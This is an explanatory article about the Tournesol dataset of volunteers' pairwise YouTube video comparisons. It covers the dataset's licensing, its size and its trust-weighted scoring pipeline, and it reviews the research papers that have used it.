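# The public Tournesol dataset of human video comparisons and its research uses

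## What does the Tournesol dataset contain, and on what terms is it released?

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos two at a time and say which should be recommended more widely. Most recommender systems, the software that chooses which films, posts or videos to show someone, instead use records of what people click, watch and share to predict what they will click, watch and share next. A non-profit association in Switzerland runs Tournesol, and its code is open source. The public dataset contains the comparisons that volunteers have chosen to make public, and anyone can download it. The platform computes its own scores from the larger full dataset, which also includes the comparisons that volunteers keep private.

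The project developed around EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Its co-founder and president, Lê Nguyên Hoang, worked on the security of artificial intelligence at MIT and EPFL and runs a YouTube channel, Science4All, with more than 220,000 subscribers, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, introduced the platform in May 2021. Fifteen of the paper's sixteen authors listed the Tournesol Association as an affiliation, and six listed EPFL. Louis Faucon, another founder, listed only the association. His documented role is as co-author of three papers: this one, a second in which Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Tournesol*, described the platform's security and scoring methods, and a 2024 paper on Solidago, the open-source software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023.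 EPFL and two technology companies, PolyConseil and Kleis, also contributed code, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*.

### Why the founders put the data first

Tournesol's founders justify the dataset by arguing that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted." Recommendation algorithms decide much of what people watch. Hoang and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2019 recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day. Most of the data these algorithms learn from is material that users have put on the web, so anyone who can shape that data can shape what the algorithms recommend. Many people try to do this, and Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in a single year.

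Several of Tournesol's founders had worked on Byzantine resilience, a learning algorithm's ability to give sound results even if a minority of its data sources behave arbitrarily or maliciously. If most of the sources are malicious, no algorithm can recover what the honest ones meant, and the task is already harder when honest people disagree. Protection therefore has to start with the data, by checking who contributes and limiting each person to one account. In 2021 the founders knew of no large dataset of ethical judgments that met this standard, and they inferred that no safe learning algorithm could yet exist.

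That last inference is the boldest step. The argument, if it works, shows that secure data is necessary for a safe algorithm, not that it is sufficient. A dataset with no fake accounts could still be full of hasty judgments. The founders acknowledge this. They expect many ratings from people who have not thought through the side effects of showing a video to millions, and they distinguish ordinary preferences from "volitions", meaning what a person would prefer to prefer. Tournesol's account checks, which rely on trusted email domains and on contributors vouching for one another, help with fake accounts but not with hasty judgments.

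The founders made the dataset public partly so that other researchers could use it to study human judgment and build safer algorithms. In the second paper, Hoang and colleagues also give security as a reason, because outsiders cannot audit comparisons they cannot see. The founders had a political aim as well. Large platforms had taken over the traditional role of journalists, teachers and public health officials in sifting information, and the founders hoped to give these professionals a way to apply their judgment at the speed of billions of decisions a minute.

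### One comparison, step by step

A contributor first picks two videos, which can be on different subjects and from different channels. Tournesol's browser extension adds buttons below each YouTube video so that viewers can compare what they have just watched or save it to a "rate-later" list. Contributors can also import their YouTube history, according to the Tournesol Association's *Tournesol Extension* page. VentureBeat noted that contributors cannot see how others voted while they are comparing videos. Their judgments may still not be fully independent, because in the 2021 design the extension displayed each video's global score, the combined score from many contributors, on the YouTube page, where a contributor could well read it first.

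By default, the contributor then judges only which of the two videos "should be largely recommended", not which one they enjoyed more. Hoang and colleagues describe this as asking contributors to take the algorithm's place and decide which video they would rather include more often in a recommendation box with limited space. The contributor answers on a slider, which records both which video they favor and how strongly. They can then compare the videos on any of nine optional criteria, each with its own slider.

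| Criterion | What a high score should mean, in the 2021 definitions |
| --- | --- |
| Should be largely recommended (default) | The video deserves recommendation at scale |
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers come away with a better picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | Data and arguments with major consequences, and plans that would have a large impact |
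| Engaging and thought-provoking | Catches a wide audience's attention and leads people to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | Motivates viewers to grow and improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Viewers can follow everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can follow it |
| Diversity and inclusion | Celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
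| Resilience to backfiring risks | Safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | Entertains and relaxes |

Researchers should not rely too heavily on these wiki definitions, because Hoang and colleagues warn that most contributors will probably go by a criterion's name and their own understanding of it. A study of the "reliable and not misleading" ratings therefore examines what contributors take those words to mean. The ten criteria also overlap. In the founders' first analysis, in May 2021, most pairs of criteria correlated only weakly, but "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" were somewhat redundant, as were "important and actionable" and "encourages better habits" to a degree. The extra criteria still carry information, since more than 50 videos at that date were Pareto-optimal,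 meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion.

Each answer becomes one record containing the contributor, the first video, the second video, the criterion and a numerical judgment. Suppose a contributor compares a climate lecture with a cooking show. She favours the lecture for wide recommendation, favours it more strongly on reliability, finds the cooking show more relaxing, and skips the other seven criteria. Her answers produce three records with the same contributor and pair of videos but different criteria and judgments.

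The scale for comparisons has changed. In 2021 the slider ran from 0 to 100, where 0 meant that the left video was far better, 50 that the two were about equal, and 100 that the right video was far better. In the second paper the judgment is a whole number from −10 to 10. Negative values favour the first video, positive values favour the second, and 0 is a tie. A value of 10 therefore means a strong preference for the left video on the old scale, but the strongest possible preference for the second video on the new one. Subtracting 50 from an old value and dividing by 5 converts it to the new range, so 20 becomes −6. But the old slider had 101 whole-number positions and the new one has 21, and the conversion doesn't establish that people used the two scales in the same way.

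Three conventions follow from how the second paper treats these records. Swapping the two videos flips the sign, so "a against b, −6" and "b against a, 6" are the same judgment. If a contributor compares the same pair again, only the latest answer counts. A skipped criterion is a missing value, not a zero, so filling the blanks with zeros would create many false ties.

In 2021 Tournesol also collected data that does not appear in the second paper's five-part record. Contributors could state their confidence in each rating from 0 to 3, with 0 equivalent to skipping, and the platform logged response times and slider movements. The founders wanted the timing data to tell considered judgments from quick ones.

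### Why comparisons and not stars

Tournesol asks contributors to compare videos, though it would have been simpler to have them give each video one to five stars. Hoang and colleagues considered star ratings and similar methods, which they called Likert scales, but feared that contributors would overuse the extreme values and that different people would use the same value to mean different things. For example, if only very rigorous viewers review a mathematics video, while easygoing viewers review a video on another topic, the mathematics video may get a lower reliability score even if it is more reliable, because the average depends on both the quality of the video and the severity of its reviewers. Comparisons remove part of that problem, since a severe reviewer is severe about both videos. Hoang and colleagues also wanted finer distinctions than a scale with a few steps allows.

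Comparisons seem to demand more thought, and Hoang and colleagues accept that fewer contributors may stay as a result, but hope for more considered answers. They cite a 2023 study by Agan and colleagues in which comparative judgments were less likely to exclude people outside the judge's own group. This is suggestive, but findings about judging people may well not apply to judging videos.

A less obvious drawback of the slider is that it partly reintroduces a problem that pure comparisons avoid. A pure comparison records only which video won. The slider also records by how much, and the founders found that contributors differ in how boldly they move it. In 2021 they plotted the ratings of two contributors who had judged similar videos, and one stayed close to the middle while the other went towards the extremes. A scoring method that ignored this would treat a difference in rating style as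 a difference of opinion.

Comparisons rate a video only relative to other videos. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of videos, the data provide no common scale for them. The founders therefore drew the dataset as a network, with a line between any two videos that someone had compared. In May 2021 the network had a dense centre, and many videos were connected to it by only a few lines.

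### Which comparisons become public

Contributors set privacy for each video rather than for each comparison. A comparison enters the public dataset only if its contributor has rated both videos publicly. If someone rates videos A and B publicly and video C privately, the dataset includes her comparison of A with B but omits her comparisons of either video with C.

The rule excludes a larger share of comparisons than of videos. If a contributor rates 80% of her videos publicly and pairs videos regardless of the setting, only about 64% of her comparisons will be in the public dataset (0.8 × 0.8). If she rates 50% publicly, only a quarter will be. The missing comparisons are probably not a random sample. According to the second paper, the private setting is for cases where people risk retaliation, such as favouring a video that criticises a government, an employer or a colleague. These judgments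 are among those that researchers studying public-interest recommendation would most want.

Private comparisons still count towards the global scores, so contributors keep their say in what Tournesol recommends. Hoang and colleagues call private comparisons a vulnerability because third parties cannot check them. As of August 2023, Tournesol did not offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would look almost the same whether or not any one person's data had gone into it. Without it, published scores could in theory reveal something about the private judgments behind them.

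In 2021, the download was a single compressed CSV file of comparisons. By August 2023, it also contained outputs of Tournesol's algorithms. The comparisons are people's own reports, whereas a particular version of the software inferred the outputs. Because the platform's scoring uses the full dataset, global scores recomputed from the public comparisons alone are unlikely to match the published ones exactly.

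The comparison record has no field for age, country or profession. Tournesol did ask contributors for their degrees, expertise and demographic details, which they could give publicly or privately. Even so, the records are at most weakly anonymous. Each belongs to a contributor, and the founders' plot of rating styles labelled the two accounts it showed by username. One username was nearly identical to the name of Hoang's YouTube channel.

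### The licence and the founders' requests

In the founding paper, Hoang and colleagues released the public dataset under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA) and linked to version 2.0 of the licence. Anyone may copy, alter and republish the data, even for profit. The two main conditions are that they credit the source and release any adapted version under the same kind of licence. A researcher who cleans the file and merges it with video transcripts can therefore publish the result, but not under more restrictive terms.

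The founders also asked reusers to act responsibly and, as far as possible, for the good of all humanity, and to avoid uses such as advertisement targeting, especially if the advertised product does not benefit the contributors or humanity. These requests are not licence terms, so a company that used the comparisons to target advertisements would not breach CC BY-SA as long as it met the conditions on credit and sharing.

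The founders also asked reusers to pay great attention to strategyproofness, a more technical request but arguably a more important one for the data. A system is strategyproof if contributors serve their own interests best by reporting what they really think. If an advertiser began to pay video makers according to their standing in the public dataset, the video makers and their fans would have a reason to exaggerate, and their exaggerations would enter the dataset that everyone else relies on. One careless reuse could therefore spoil the data for other users, and the licence does not prevent this.

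The share-alike condition also does not make clear whether a model trained on the comparisons counts as an adaptation of them. Creative Commons wrote version 2.0 in 2004 and did not have such models in mind.

These terms do not apply to the software. The Tournesol Association publishes Solidago under the GNU Lesser General Public License, version 3, which covers the code but not the judgments it processes. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the licence of the platform's main code repository only as "other", which does not show the data's licence either. The CC BY-SA statement dates from May 2021, so anyone republishing a later download should follow the licence notice that comes with it.

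### How large the dataset is

The totals that Tournesol has published describe the platform as a whole.

| Date | People | Videos | Comparisons | What the figures count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | over 7,000 contributors | over 27,000 | over 137,000 | Full dataset: everything the platform had collected |
| September 2024 | over 10,000 active users | over 35,000 | over 190,000 | Platform totals, so apparently the full dataset |

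These totals include data that contributors have kept private, so the public dataset is smaller. The rise from 7,000 to 10,000 people is only a rough guide to growth, because one row counts "active users" and the other counts contributors, which may not be the same.

The comparison counts suggest that contributions slowed. In August 2023, Hoang and colleagues reported more than 2,000 new comparisons a week. At that pace, the total would have passed 240,000 by September 2024. Instead, it rose by about 53,000, or roughly 900 a week. The August rate may reflect a busy period, and both totals are rounded, but rounding alone cannot explain a gap of that size.

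The dataset's 190,000 comparisons are a tiny number next to the behavioural data of a large platform. They average about 19 per active user, but probably few users are close to that average, since in 2021 a handful of contributors already supplied most of the ratings and the majority supplied very few. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video has been compared about 11 times. The 35,000 videos can form some 612 million different pairs, of which contributors have compared at most about 0.03%. A ranking therefore has to come from a statistical model that uses these comparisons to infer how the remaining pairs would compare.

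## How are comparisons turned into scores?

Tournesol computes its published scores with such a model, so they can change when the model changes, even if nobody has added a comparison. Tournesol has rebuilt its model more than once. The 2021 version fitted everyone's scores in a single calculation, Hoang and colleagues' second paper describes a four-step pipeline, and Solidago has six steps. Researchers who use published scores should therefore record when they downloaded them.

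### The 2021 method

The first version started from the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for inferring hidden strengths from wins and losses. Each video gets a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the higher-scoring video is to win a comparison. A gap of one point makes it about 2.7 times as likely to win as to lose.

Hoang and colleagues converted the old 0-to-100 slider into a number r between −1 and 1. Their 2021 paper contradicts itself on the sign. In its description of the slider, a positive r favours the right-hand video, but a sentence introducing the formula makes r = 1 a vote for the first video. The formula agrees with the slider if the first video is the one on the left, so the sensible reading is that a positive r favours the second, right-hand video. If t is the first video's score minus the second's, each comparison adds this penalty:

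ln(1 + exp(r × t))

The software searched for the scores with the smallest total penalty. When r is 1, the penalty shrinks as t falls, that is, as the second video's score rises relative to the first's.

The total also included two other terms. One penalised the distance between a contributor's individual score for a video and the video's global score, with a weight of R/(3 + R), where R is the number of times the contributor had compared that video. Three comparisons gave a weight of 1/2 and nine gave 3/4, so each extra comparison increased the contributor's influence by less than the one before. The other term penalised global scores for moving away from zero, which limited how far a few contributors could move a video's score.

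The first of these terms used plain distance instead of squared distance, so a contributor with an extreme opinion had no more influence on the global score than one with a moderate opinion. With very many active contributors, the global score would approach the median of their individual scores.

The global score also pulled individual scores towards it. This is useful when someone has compared a video only once or twice. But it means an individual score from 2021 partly reflects other people's opinions, so anyone using those scores to measure disagreement would probably underestimate it. Only verified contributors affected the global scores. The software then fitted unverified contributors' individual scores around those global scores.

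Tournesol's first model made poor use of the slider. Its worst flaw was its treatment of ties. If r is 0, the penalty is ln 2 whatever the two scores are, so an answer of "no difference" had the same effect as no answer, as Hoang and colleagues themselves pointed out. For any other r, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so even a mild preference pushed the two scores apart without limit, though with less force than a full-strength answer.

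### Trust and voting rights

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the six steps of the current pipeline: trust, voting rights, individual scores, a common scale, aggregation and display. The first two steps determine how much weight each contributor gets, regardless of which videos they prefer.

Trust runs from 0 to 1. In the paper, a contributor with a verified email address from a trusted domain starts at 1. A World Health Organization address qualifies, but a Proton Mail address does not, because anyone can open several accounts there. Everyone else starts at 0 and can gain trust only if a verified contributor vouches for them, directly or through a chain of other people.

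When someone vouches for others, the software divides the voucher's trust among them and five imaginary extra people, then deducts 20%. A fully trusted contributor who vouches for one person therefore passes on about 0.13 (0.8 × 1/6), and one who vouches for five people passes 0.08 to each. Without the imaginary people, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, which would discourage people from vouching for more than one person. One person's vouches can provably change the total trust in the network by at most four times that person's own trust, however many fake accounts the person creates.

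The software then sets each contributor's voting right on each video. This is based on the contributor's trust, but Tournesol's users wanted untrusted contributors to count for something, so the software raises everyone below a certain minimum to that minimum. It sets the minimum as high as it can without adding more total voting weight than 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of the people who compared the video.

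If 10 fully trusted contributors and 100 with no trust all compare a video publicly, the allowance is 3, so each untrusted contributor gets a voting right of 0.03. Together, the 100 have less than a third of the weight of the 10. If only two people have compared the video and neither has any trust, the allowance gives both a full vote. Rating a video privately halves a contributor's voting right on it.

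### Individual scores

The third step computes raw scores from one contributor's comparisons at a time, so other people's opinions no longer affect these scores. It uses the generalized Bradley-Terry model. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues developed this model in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023), partly to give Tournesol's scoring a sounder basis.

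To build a model of this kind, one only has to say how people would answer if two videos were equally good. The mathematics then tilts that distribution towards whichever video has the higher score. Tournesol assumes that for two equally good videos every slider position is equally likely. That is a little odd as psychology, since one would expect most answers to fall near the middle, but it gives a convenient formula. With r now the slider value divided by 10, and t again the first score minus the second, each comparison adds

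ln(sinh t / t) + r × t

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The software also adds 0.01 times the sum of the contributor's squared scores. This is half the "prior weight" of 0.02, and it stops scores from running off to infinity. The first part of the formula is smallest when the gap is zero, so a tie now draws two scores together.

Hoang and colleagues compare video scores to the positions of pebbles that sit in a valley and are joined by springs. Each comparison is a spring whose natural length depends on the slider, and the prior weight is the slope that pulls every pebble towards the bottom. A tie gives a natural length of zero, and a half-strength preference gives about 1.8. A full-strength preference gives an infinite natural length, so only the slope stops the pebbles from moving apart indefinitely.

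The table shows raw scores, before any scaling, calculated from a contributor's only comparison using the 2024 parameters.

| Strength of preference on the slider | Raw score of the preferred video | Raw score of the other video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (tie) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.86 | −0.86 |
| 9 | +3.09 | −3.09 |
| 10 | +5.00 | −5.00 |

The last row is easy to check. The two scores are equal and opposite, and the total penalty is smallest when 0.01t + coth t − 1/t = 1, where t is the gap between the scores and coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. For a large gap, coth t is almost exactly 1, which leaves 0.01t = 1/t, so the gap is 10 and the scores are +5 and −5.

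The slider's effect on scores is far from linear. Moving from 9 to 10 adds 1.91 to the preferred video's score, more than twice as much as the first five positions combined. The difference in rating style that the founders noticed in 2021 therefore makes some users' raw scores much more spread out than others'.

The prior weight matters about as much. The same full-strength comparison would give scores of about ±1.6 with a weight of 0.2 and about ±15.8 with a weight of 0.002. Hoang and colleagues tried both and found that only videos with many comparisons reached extreme scores with the larger weight. They worried that with the smaller weight, a single comparison could be enough to produce an extreme score.

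Fageot and colleagues proved that these scores are monotone, meaning that if a contributor changes a comparison in a video's favour and leaves the rest alone, that video's score never falls. This isn't obvious, because each score depends on all of the contributor's comparisons. They also proved that any one comparison has a bounded effect on the scores, which limits how much a misclick can change them.

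Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that the model gives a score of zero to any video a contributor has never compared. Each contributor's raw scores always add up to zero, so if someone compares only superb lectures, some of the lectures will still get negative scores.

Each raw score has an uncertainty margin on either side, equal to how far the score can move in that direction before the contributor's answers become 2.7 times less likely under the model. After the single full-strength comparison in the table, the winner's score could be about 6.3 lower or any amount higher, because a much better video could have won by the same amount. The wider the margin, the less that score can affect the global score.

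### A common scale

Raw scores from different people are not yet comparable, so Tournesol aligns them with an adapted version of a method called Mehestan. The method uses pairs of videos that two contributors both scored clearly apart. If the gap is 2 points for one contributor and 6 for the other, multiplying the first contributor's scores by 3 would make the gaps equal. The software combines such multipliers using a version of the median that resists outliers. It then adds a number to each contributor's scores so that different contributors' scores line up on the videos they share.

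Most contributors have compared too few videos for their scores to be aligned well with everyone else's, and Tournesol's server, with four processor cores and no graphics card, could not align every pair of contributors often enough. Tournesol therefore takes up to 100 of its most active contributors with trust of at least 0.1, aligns their scores with one another, and then fits everyone else's scores to theirs. The scoring habits of these contributors set the units for all scores, but don't determine which videos score well.

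The software then adjusts the scores in two ways. Contributors mostly compare videos they think well of, so it first moves the zero point down to the score that 15% of rated videos fall below. Tournesol in effect assumes that 15% of the videos on its platform are less recommendable than a random YouTube video. Hoang and colleagues chose that figure by looking at how the scores spread out under different settings, not by measuring it, so researchers shouldn't treat a score just above zero as a sign of approval. The software then divides all scores by a measure of spread chosen to cover about 90% of them. A standard deviation would have worked badly because many scaled scores lay more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

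### Global scores and the threshold of 20

For each video, the fifth step finds the global score m that minimises m²/(2 × 0.1) plus a penalty for its distance from each contributor's scaled score. Each contributor pulls m towards their own score with a force no greater than their voting right, while the first term pulls m towards zero with a force of m/0.1. These forces balance at the minimum, so m cannot be further from zero than 0.1 times the total voting rights. The 0.1 is the resilience parameter, and a smaller value gives each person less influence. The sixth step converts m to a displayed score between −100 and 100 with the formula 100m/√(1 + m²).

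Tournesol makes the upward and downward pulls unequal so that, as contributors become numerous, m approaches the 0.2 quantile, the score that about 80% of the voting weight meets or exceeds. Equal pulls would bring m close to the median. Suppose a thousand contributors with equal votes all give video A a scaled score of 1, while half of them give video B a 4 and the other half a −1. B has the higher average, 1.5 against 1, but at the 0.2 quantile A gets about 1 and B about −1. Hoang and colleagues wanted this result because they prefer videos that nearly everyone finds good to videos that half the community finds excellent and the other half very bad. However, a minority with a little over a fifth of the voting weight can hold down the score of a video that everyone else values, even if the video is accurate and the minority is wrong.

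A low quantile requires giving contributors whose scores lie below m four times the weight of those whose scores lie above it. The formula printed in the 2024 paper reverses these weights, which would produce roughly the 0.8 quantile and favour divisive videos. This is probably a slip, because the paper's own proof that the method finds the right quantile puts the larger weight on the lower scores, which fits the stated aim. For anyone rebuilding the pipeline, the code is a safer source for the weights.

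The discrepancy affects how many people it takes to get a video recommended. Tournesol does not recommend videos with a displayed global score below 20. The next table gives the highest score that contributors with full voting rights could produce under the 2024 parameters. Uncertainty in their individual scores would lower these figures.

| Contributors | Ceiling if upward pulls have full force | Ceiling if upward pulls have a quarter of full force |
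| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 28.7 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 66.9 | 21.9 |

Hoang and colleagues themselves calculate the 19.6 for two contributors and conclude that a recommendation takes at least three. This minimum holds on either reading, but with quarter-force pulls a recommendation would actually take nine. They also observed that, with the resilience parameter at 0.2, three contributors could already raise a video's score above 40. This supports the full-force column, because quarter-force pulls would have raised the score only to about 15. But they don't list the quantile among the settings for those trials, which may have used a plain median.

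However many untrusted contributors compare a video, their voting rights add up to at most 2, so on their own they cannot raise its score above 19.6, which is below the threshold. The protection is much weaker if a fully trusted contributor also compares the video. That person and two untrusted accounts would each have a full vote, and on the full-force reading three votes are enough to reach the threshold.

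Global scores are hard to interpret without the number of contributors, because a low score can have two different causes. A video that only two people have compared will score at most 19.6, even if both adore it, and a video that hundreds of people find mediocre may score just as low. The first case must be common, because Tournesol has so few comparisons per video.

The conversion to a displayed score also compresses extreme values. Displayed scores of 50, 90 and 99 correspond to values of m of about 0.58, 2.06 and 7.0, so the nine points from 90 to 99 span a much wider range of m than the forty points from 50 to 90. It is safer to convert scores back to m before averaging or subtracting them.

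Most of these parameters also appear in Tournesol's *Pipeline*, an undated page of the software's documentation. The quantile, the resilience parameter, the 15% shift and the 90% spread are the same as in the paper. The prior weight is slightly higher, at 1/49, which changes the ±5 in the first example to ±4.95. A verified email address gives trust of 0.8 instead of 1, but this doesn't change the ceilings, because the allowance still raises small groups of verified contributors to full votes. The page lists the software's defaults, which a website running Solidago can change. Hoang and colleagues wrote that Tournesol might change the resilience parameter as the platform became more important. At 0.05, a value they tried and thought too strict, a video would need at least five contributors to pass 20.

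## Which studies have used the data, and what did they find?

Two papers report results from Tournesol's own data. Hoang and colleagues (2021) analysed the comparisons the platform held at the time, and Hoang and colleagues (2024) used the full dataset to choose Solidago's settings. Four others address problems Tournesol faces, but their tests mainly use simulated people. Fageot and colleagues (2023) developed the platform's scoring model. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) looked for a fair way to combine scores from people who have each judged only a few items. Fageot and colleagues (2025) studied how to score videos that a contributor has never compared, and in *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) studied whether to collect ratings as well as comparisons. Hoang co-authored all six papers, so none is an independent check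 on the data.

### What the 2021 analysis found

Hoang and colleagues found that ratings for reliability, clarity and low backfiring risk were correlated, which has at least two possible explanations. Clear videos may really tend to be more reliable, or contributors who like a video may rate it higher on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlations don't show which explanation is right. This matters to anyone who wants to use the reliability ratings as a measure of accuracy, because if there is a halo effect, a model trained on those ratings would partly learn which videos contributors liked.

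The correlations fell when the founders kept only the top 10% of videos. They had expected this because of Berkson's paradox, which arises when cases are selected by overall quality. A video that is hard to follow can reach the top 10% only if it is unusually strong in some other way. Among top videos, weakness on one criterion therefore tends to go with strength on another, even if the two are unrelated in general. Tournesol's users mostly see top videos, so the optional criteria are more useful to them than the overall correlations suggest. The same effect probably lowers the correlations in the whole dataset, since contributors mostly compare videos they already think well of. The criteria may therefore overlap more across all of YouTube than on Tournesol.

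For at least 50 videos, no other video scored higher on every criterion. The founders attributed this to the many trade-offs possible among ten criteria, and took it as support for letting users choose how much each criterion counts. Many more videos had three or fewer others ahead of them on every criterion, which the founders attributed to contributors' habit of rating videos they consider worth recommending.

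These counts may not be very informative, because they would be high even if the scores were random noise. With random scores, a video would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten criteria, so at least 70% of a set of 300 videos would be unbeaten. The correlations are better evidence that the criteria measure different things.

The ranking of videos changed when the founders recomputed the scores with different settings, which is another reason to treat the scores with caution. The founders were not surprised, because some videos had far more ratings than others, and the settings matter most for videos with few ratings.

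They left open how to combine the nine optional criteria into one judgment. They thought a weighted sum may not be enough, because going from misleading to reasonably reliable improves a video far more than going from reasonably reliable to extremely reliable. They proposed testing different combinations against contributors' answers on the default criterion, which anyone with the public dataset could also do.

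### How real scores shaped Solidago's settings

In 2024, Hoang and colleagues used real scores to set the prior weight, the shift of the zero point, the measure of spread and the resilience parameter. They computed scores with several values of each and plotted them by how many comparisons or contributors a video had. They wanted individual scores to have roughly the same distribution for any video that a contributor had compared at least three times, and the global scores of heavily compared videos to be well spread out.

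For example, when they based the measure of spread on half of the scores instead of 90%, many individual scores ended up at −100 or 100. With the zero point at the 15% mark, most individual scores were around 50, which left room for the best videos to score clearly higher.

This procedure checks whether the scores are well spread, not whether they are accurate, so a method could do well on it and still put the wrong videos at the top. The team did not survey users about the new scores, though several active contributors told them that Solidago interpreted their comparisons much better than the previous system.

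Hoang and colleagues note that the public dataset gives similar graphs, which makes this one of the easier results for outsiders to check.

### Why the accuracy tests use simulated people

Measuring a scoring method's accuracy requires knowing the "true" scores that Tournesol contributors would give videos, and nobody knows them. The comparisons are the only evidence of these scores, and the method has already used them. In a simulation, researchers invent the true scores, generate noisy comparisons from them, and check how closely the method recovers those scores. They can also add as many dishonest users as they like, whereas nobody knows for certain who is dishonest on the real platform.

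As a partial alternative that needs no true scores, a researcher could hide some of each contributor's real comparisons, compute scores from the rest, and see how well those scores predict the hidden answers. This would test the individual scores, but not whether the global scores are fair or hard to manipulate.

The simulations are small next to the platform itself.

| Paper | Simulated people | Items | Runs per setting |
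| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allouah and colleagues, 2022 | 150, plus attackers in one test | 300 | 20 |
| Fageot and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 500 | 10 |
| Hoang and colleagues, 2024 | 30 | 50 or 100 | 100 |
| Fageot and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 25 or 20 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Fageot and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 100 | Varies |

### One person's scores

In 2023, Fageot and colleagues simulated the step that turns one person's comparisons into scores. In two of the three experiments, the simulated person compared about 20% of all possible pairs of 500 items, or roughly 25,000 pairs. The average active Tournesol user has made about 19 comparisons.

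One of these experiments varied the number of positions on the slider. The error fell as the number rose, approaching that of a continuous scale. Tournesol's 21 positions are a compromise between lower error and a manageable choice for contributors. A second experiment varied the prior weight, and a small weight gave slightly better results than none. A third varied the share of pairs that the person compared, which strongly affected accuracy. This result is probably the most relevant to Tournesol, where most people make very few comparisons.

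Fageot and colleagues say that these simulations are not realistic. The simulated answers came from the same family of models that then scored them. A finer slider helps someone who answers exactly as the model assumes, but real contributors may not be able to tell a preference of 6 from one of 7.

The paper's mathematical guarantees don't depend on simulations, but they can be loose. With Tournesol's prior weight, changing one comparison can move all of a person's raw scores, taken together, by at most about 283 points. A first full-strength comparison moves two scores by only 5 points each, so the limit is far too high to predict the usual effect of a misclick.

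### Different people's scores

Allouah and colleagues worked on the next step, putting different people's scores on a common scale. Stretching each person's scores so that their worst item gets 0 and their best gets 1 fails when people have judged different items. In one of the paper's examples, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One person scores the first three and another scores the last three, and they agree completely. After stretching, the third item gets 1 from the first person but only 2/3 from the second, because only the second scored a better item.

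Allouah and colleagues proved that no reasonable method of this kind, which rescales each person without looking at the others, can always recover even unanimous preferences. Mehestan, their own method and the basis of Solidago's common scale, does look at the others. It provably recovers unanimous preferences if every two people share at least two items that each of them scored differently, and if the number of people who scored each item exceeds

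(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

Here L is the most that one person can change any final score. A smaller L requires more participants. With L at 0.1, even the four-item example needs more than 1,280 people per item. The average Tournesol video has appeared in only about 11 comparisons, so it has far too few participants for the guarantee to apply.

The formula gives a number of people that is always enough, but the method can work with far fewer. In the simulations, 150 people scored random selections of 300 items. To make the task harder, Allouah and colleagues removed the scores that half of the people gave the best 20% of items and the scores that the other half gave the worst 20%. Taking the median of the unadjusted scores failed to recover the true ones. Mehestan succeeded once people had scored enough items, while stretching the scores and then taking the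 median did not. But when people had scored very few items, stretching did better, because Mehestan needs people who have scored the same items and there were too few of them.

In another test, honest people each scored about 8% of the items, while attackers scored every item and all submitted the same random scores. Mehestan performed much better with the limit on influence, L, set to 0.1 than with no limit.

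Tournesol's data are much sparser than this. Its average active user can have compared at most 38 of the 35,000 videos, or about 0.1%. Contributors don't choose videos at random, so their choices overlap more than that figure suggests, but many contributors are probably in the range where Mehestan performs poorly.

### The whole pipeline

Hoang and colleagues then tested all of Solidago's steps together. In the first experiment, 30 simulated people compared 50 videos. The trustworthy people had varied tastes but broadly agreed, while the untrustworthy ones preferred the opposite of the consensus and vouched for one another. The researchers varied the share of trustworthy people from 1% to 100% and measured the correlation between the true scores and Solidago's global scores.

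With a low resilience parameter, the correlation was positive even when trustworthy people were in the minority. (The paper has "a majority of trustworthy users" here, but the sentence only makes sense if the majority is untrustworthy.) When most people were trustworthy, higher values gave more accurate scores. Tournesol uses 0.1, the lowest value tested, so it gives up some accuracy for protection against attacks.

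The second experiment used 100 videos to study the effect of people's tendency to compare videos they already like. This tendency made the global scores less accurate, most of all when the limit on influence in the common-scale step was so tight that Solidago hardly rescaled anyone's scores.

These tests don't cover Tournesol's rule that favours consensus, because their published settings combine people's scores with a median, whereas the platform uses the 0.2 quantile. They include only 30 people, and the group that sets the common scale has room for 100, so they probably don't test how less active contributors are fitted to that group either. The attackers are also unsophisticated, whereas a real campaign would be more likely to concentrate on a few videos that hardly anyone else had compared.

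### Scoring videos that nobody has compared

Contributors will never compare more than a tiny fraction of YouTube, so it would help to estimate a video's score from similar videos. In 2025 Fageot and colleagues asked whether a model could do this and still be monotone, meaning that preferring a video never lowers its score. This property is easy to violate. For example, a model might score each video by multiplying its length by a learned number. If a contributor prefers a one-hour lecture to a two-hour one, the model can fit this answer only by lowering the number, which lowers the scores of both lectures, including the one she preferred.

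Fageot and colleagues found a class of models that avoid the problem. In the simplest, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own, so a good comparison for one video also raises the estimates for other videos on the channel. They proved that this model is monotone. Monotonicity can fail if the model also groups videos another way, such as by topic, and they give a counterexample with five items.

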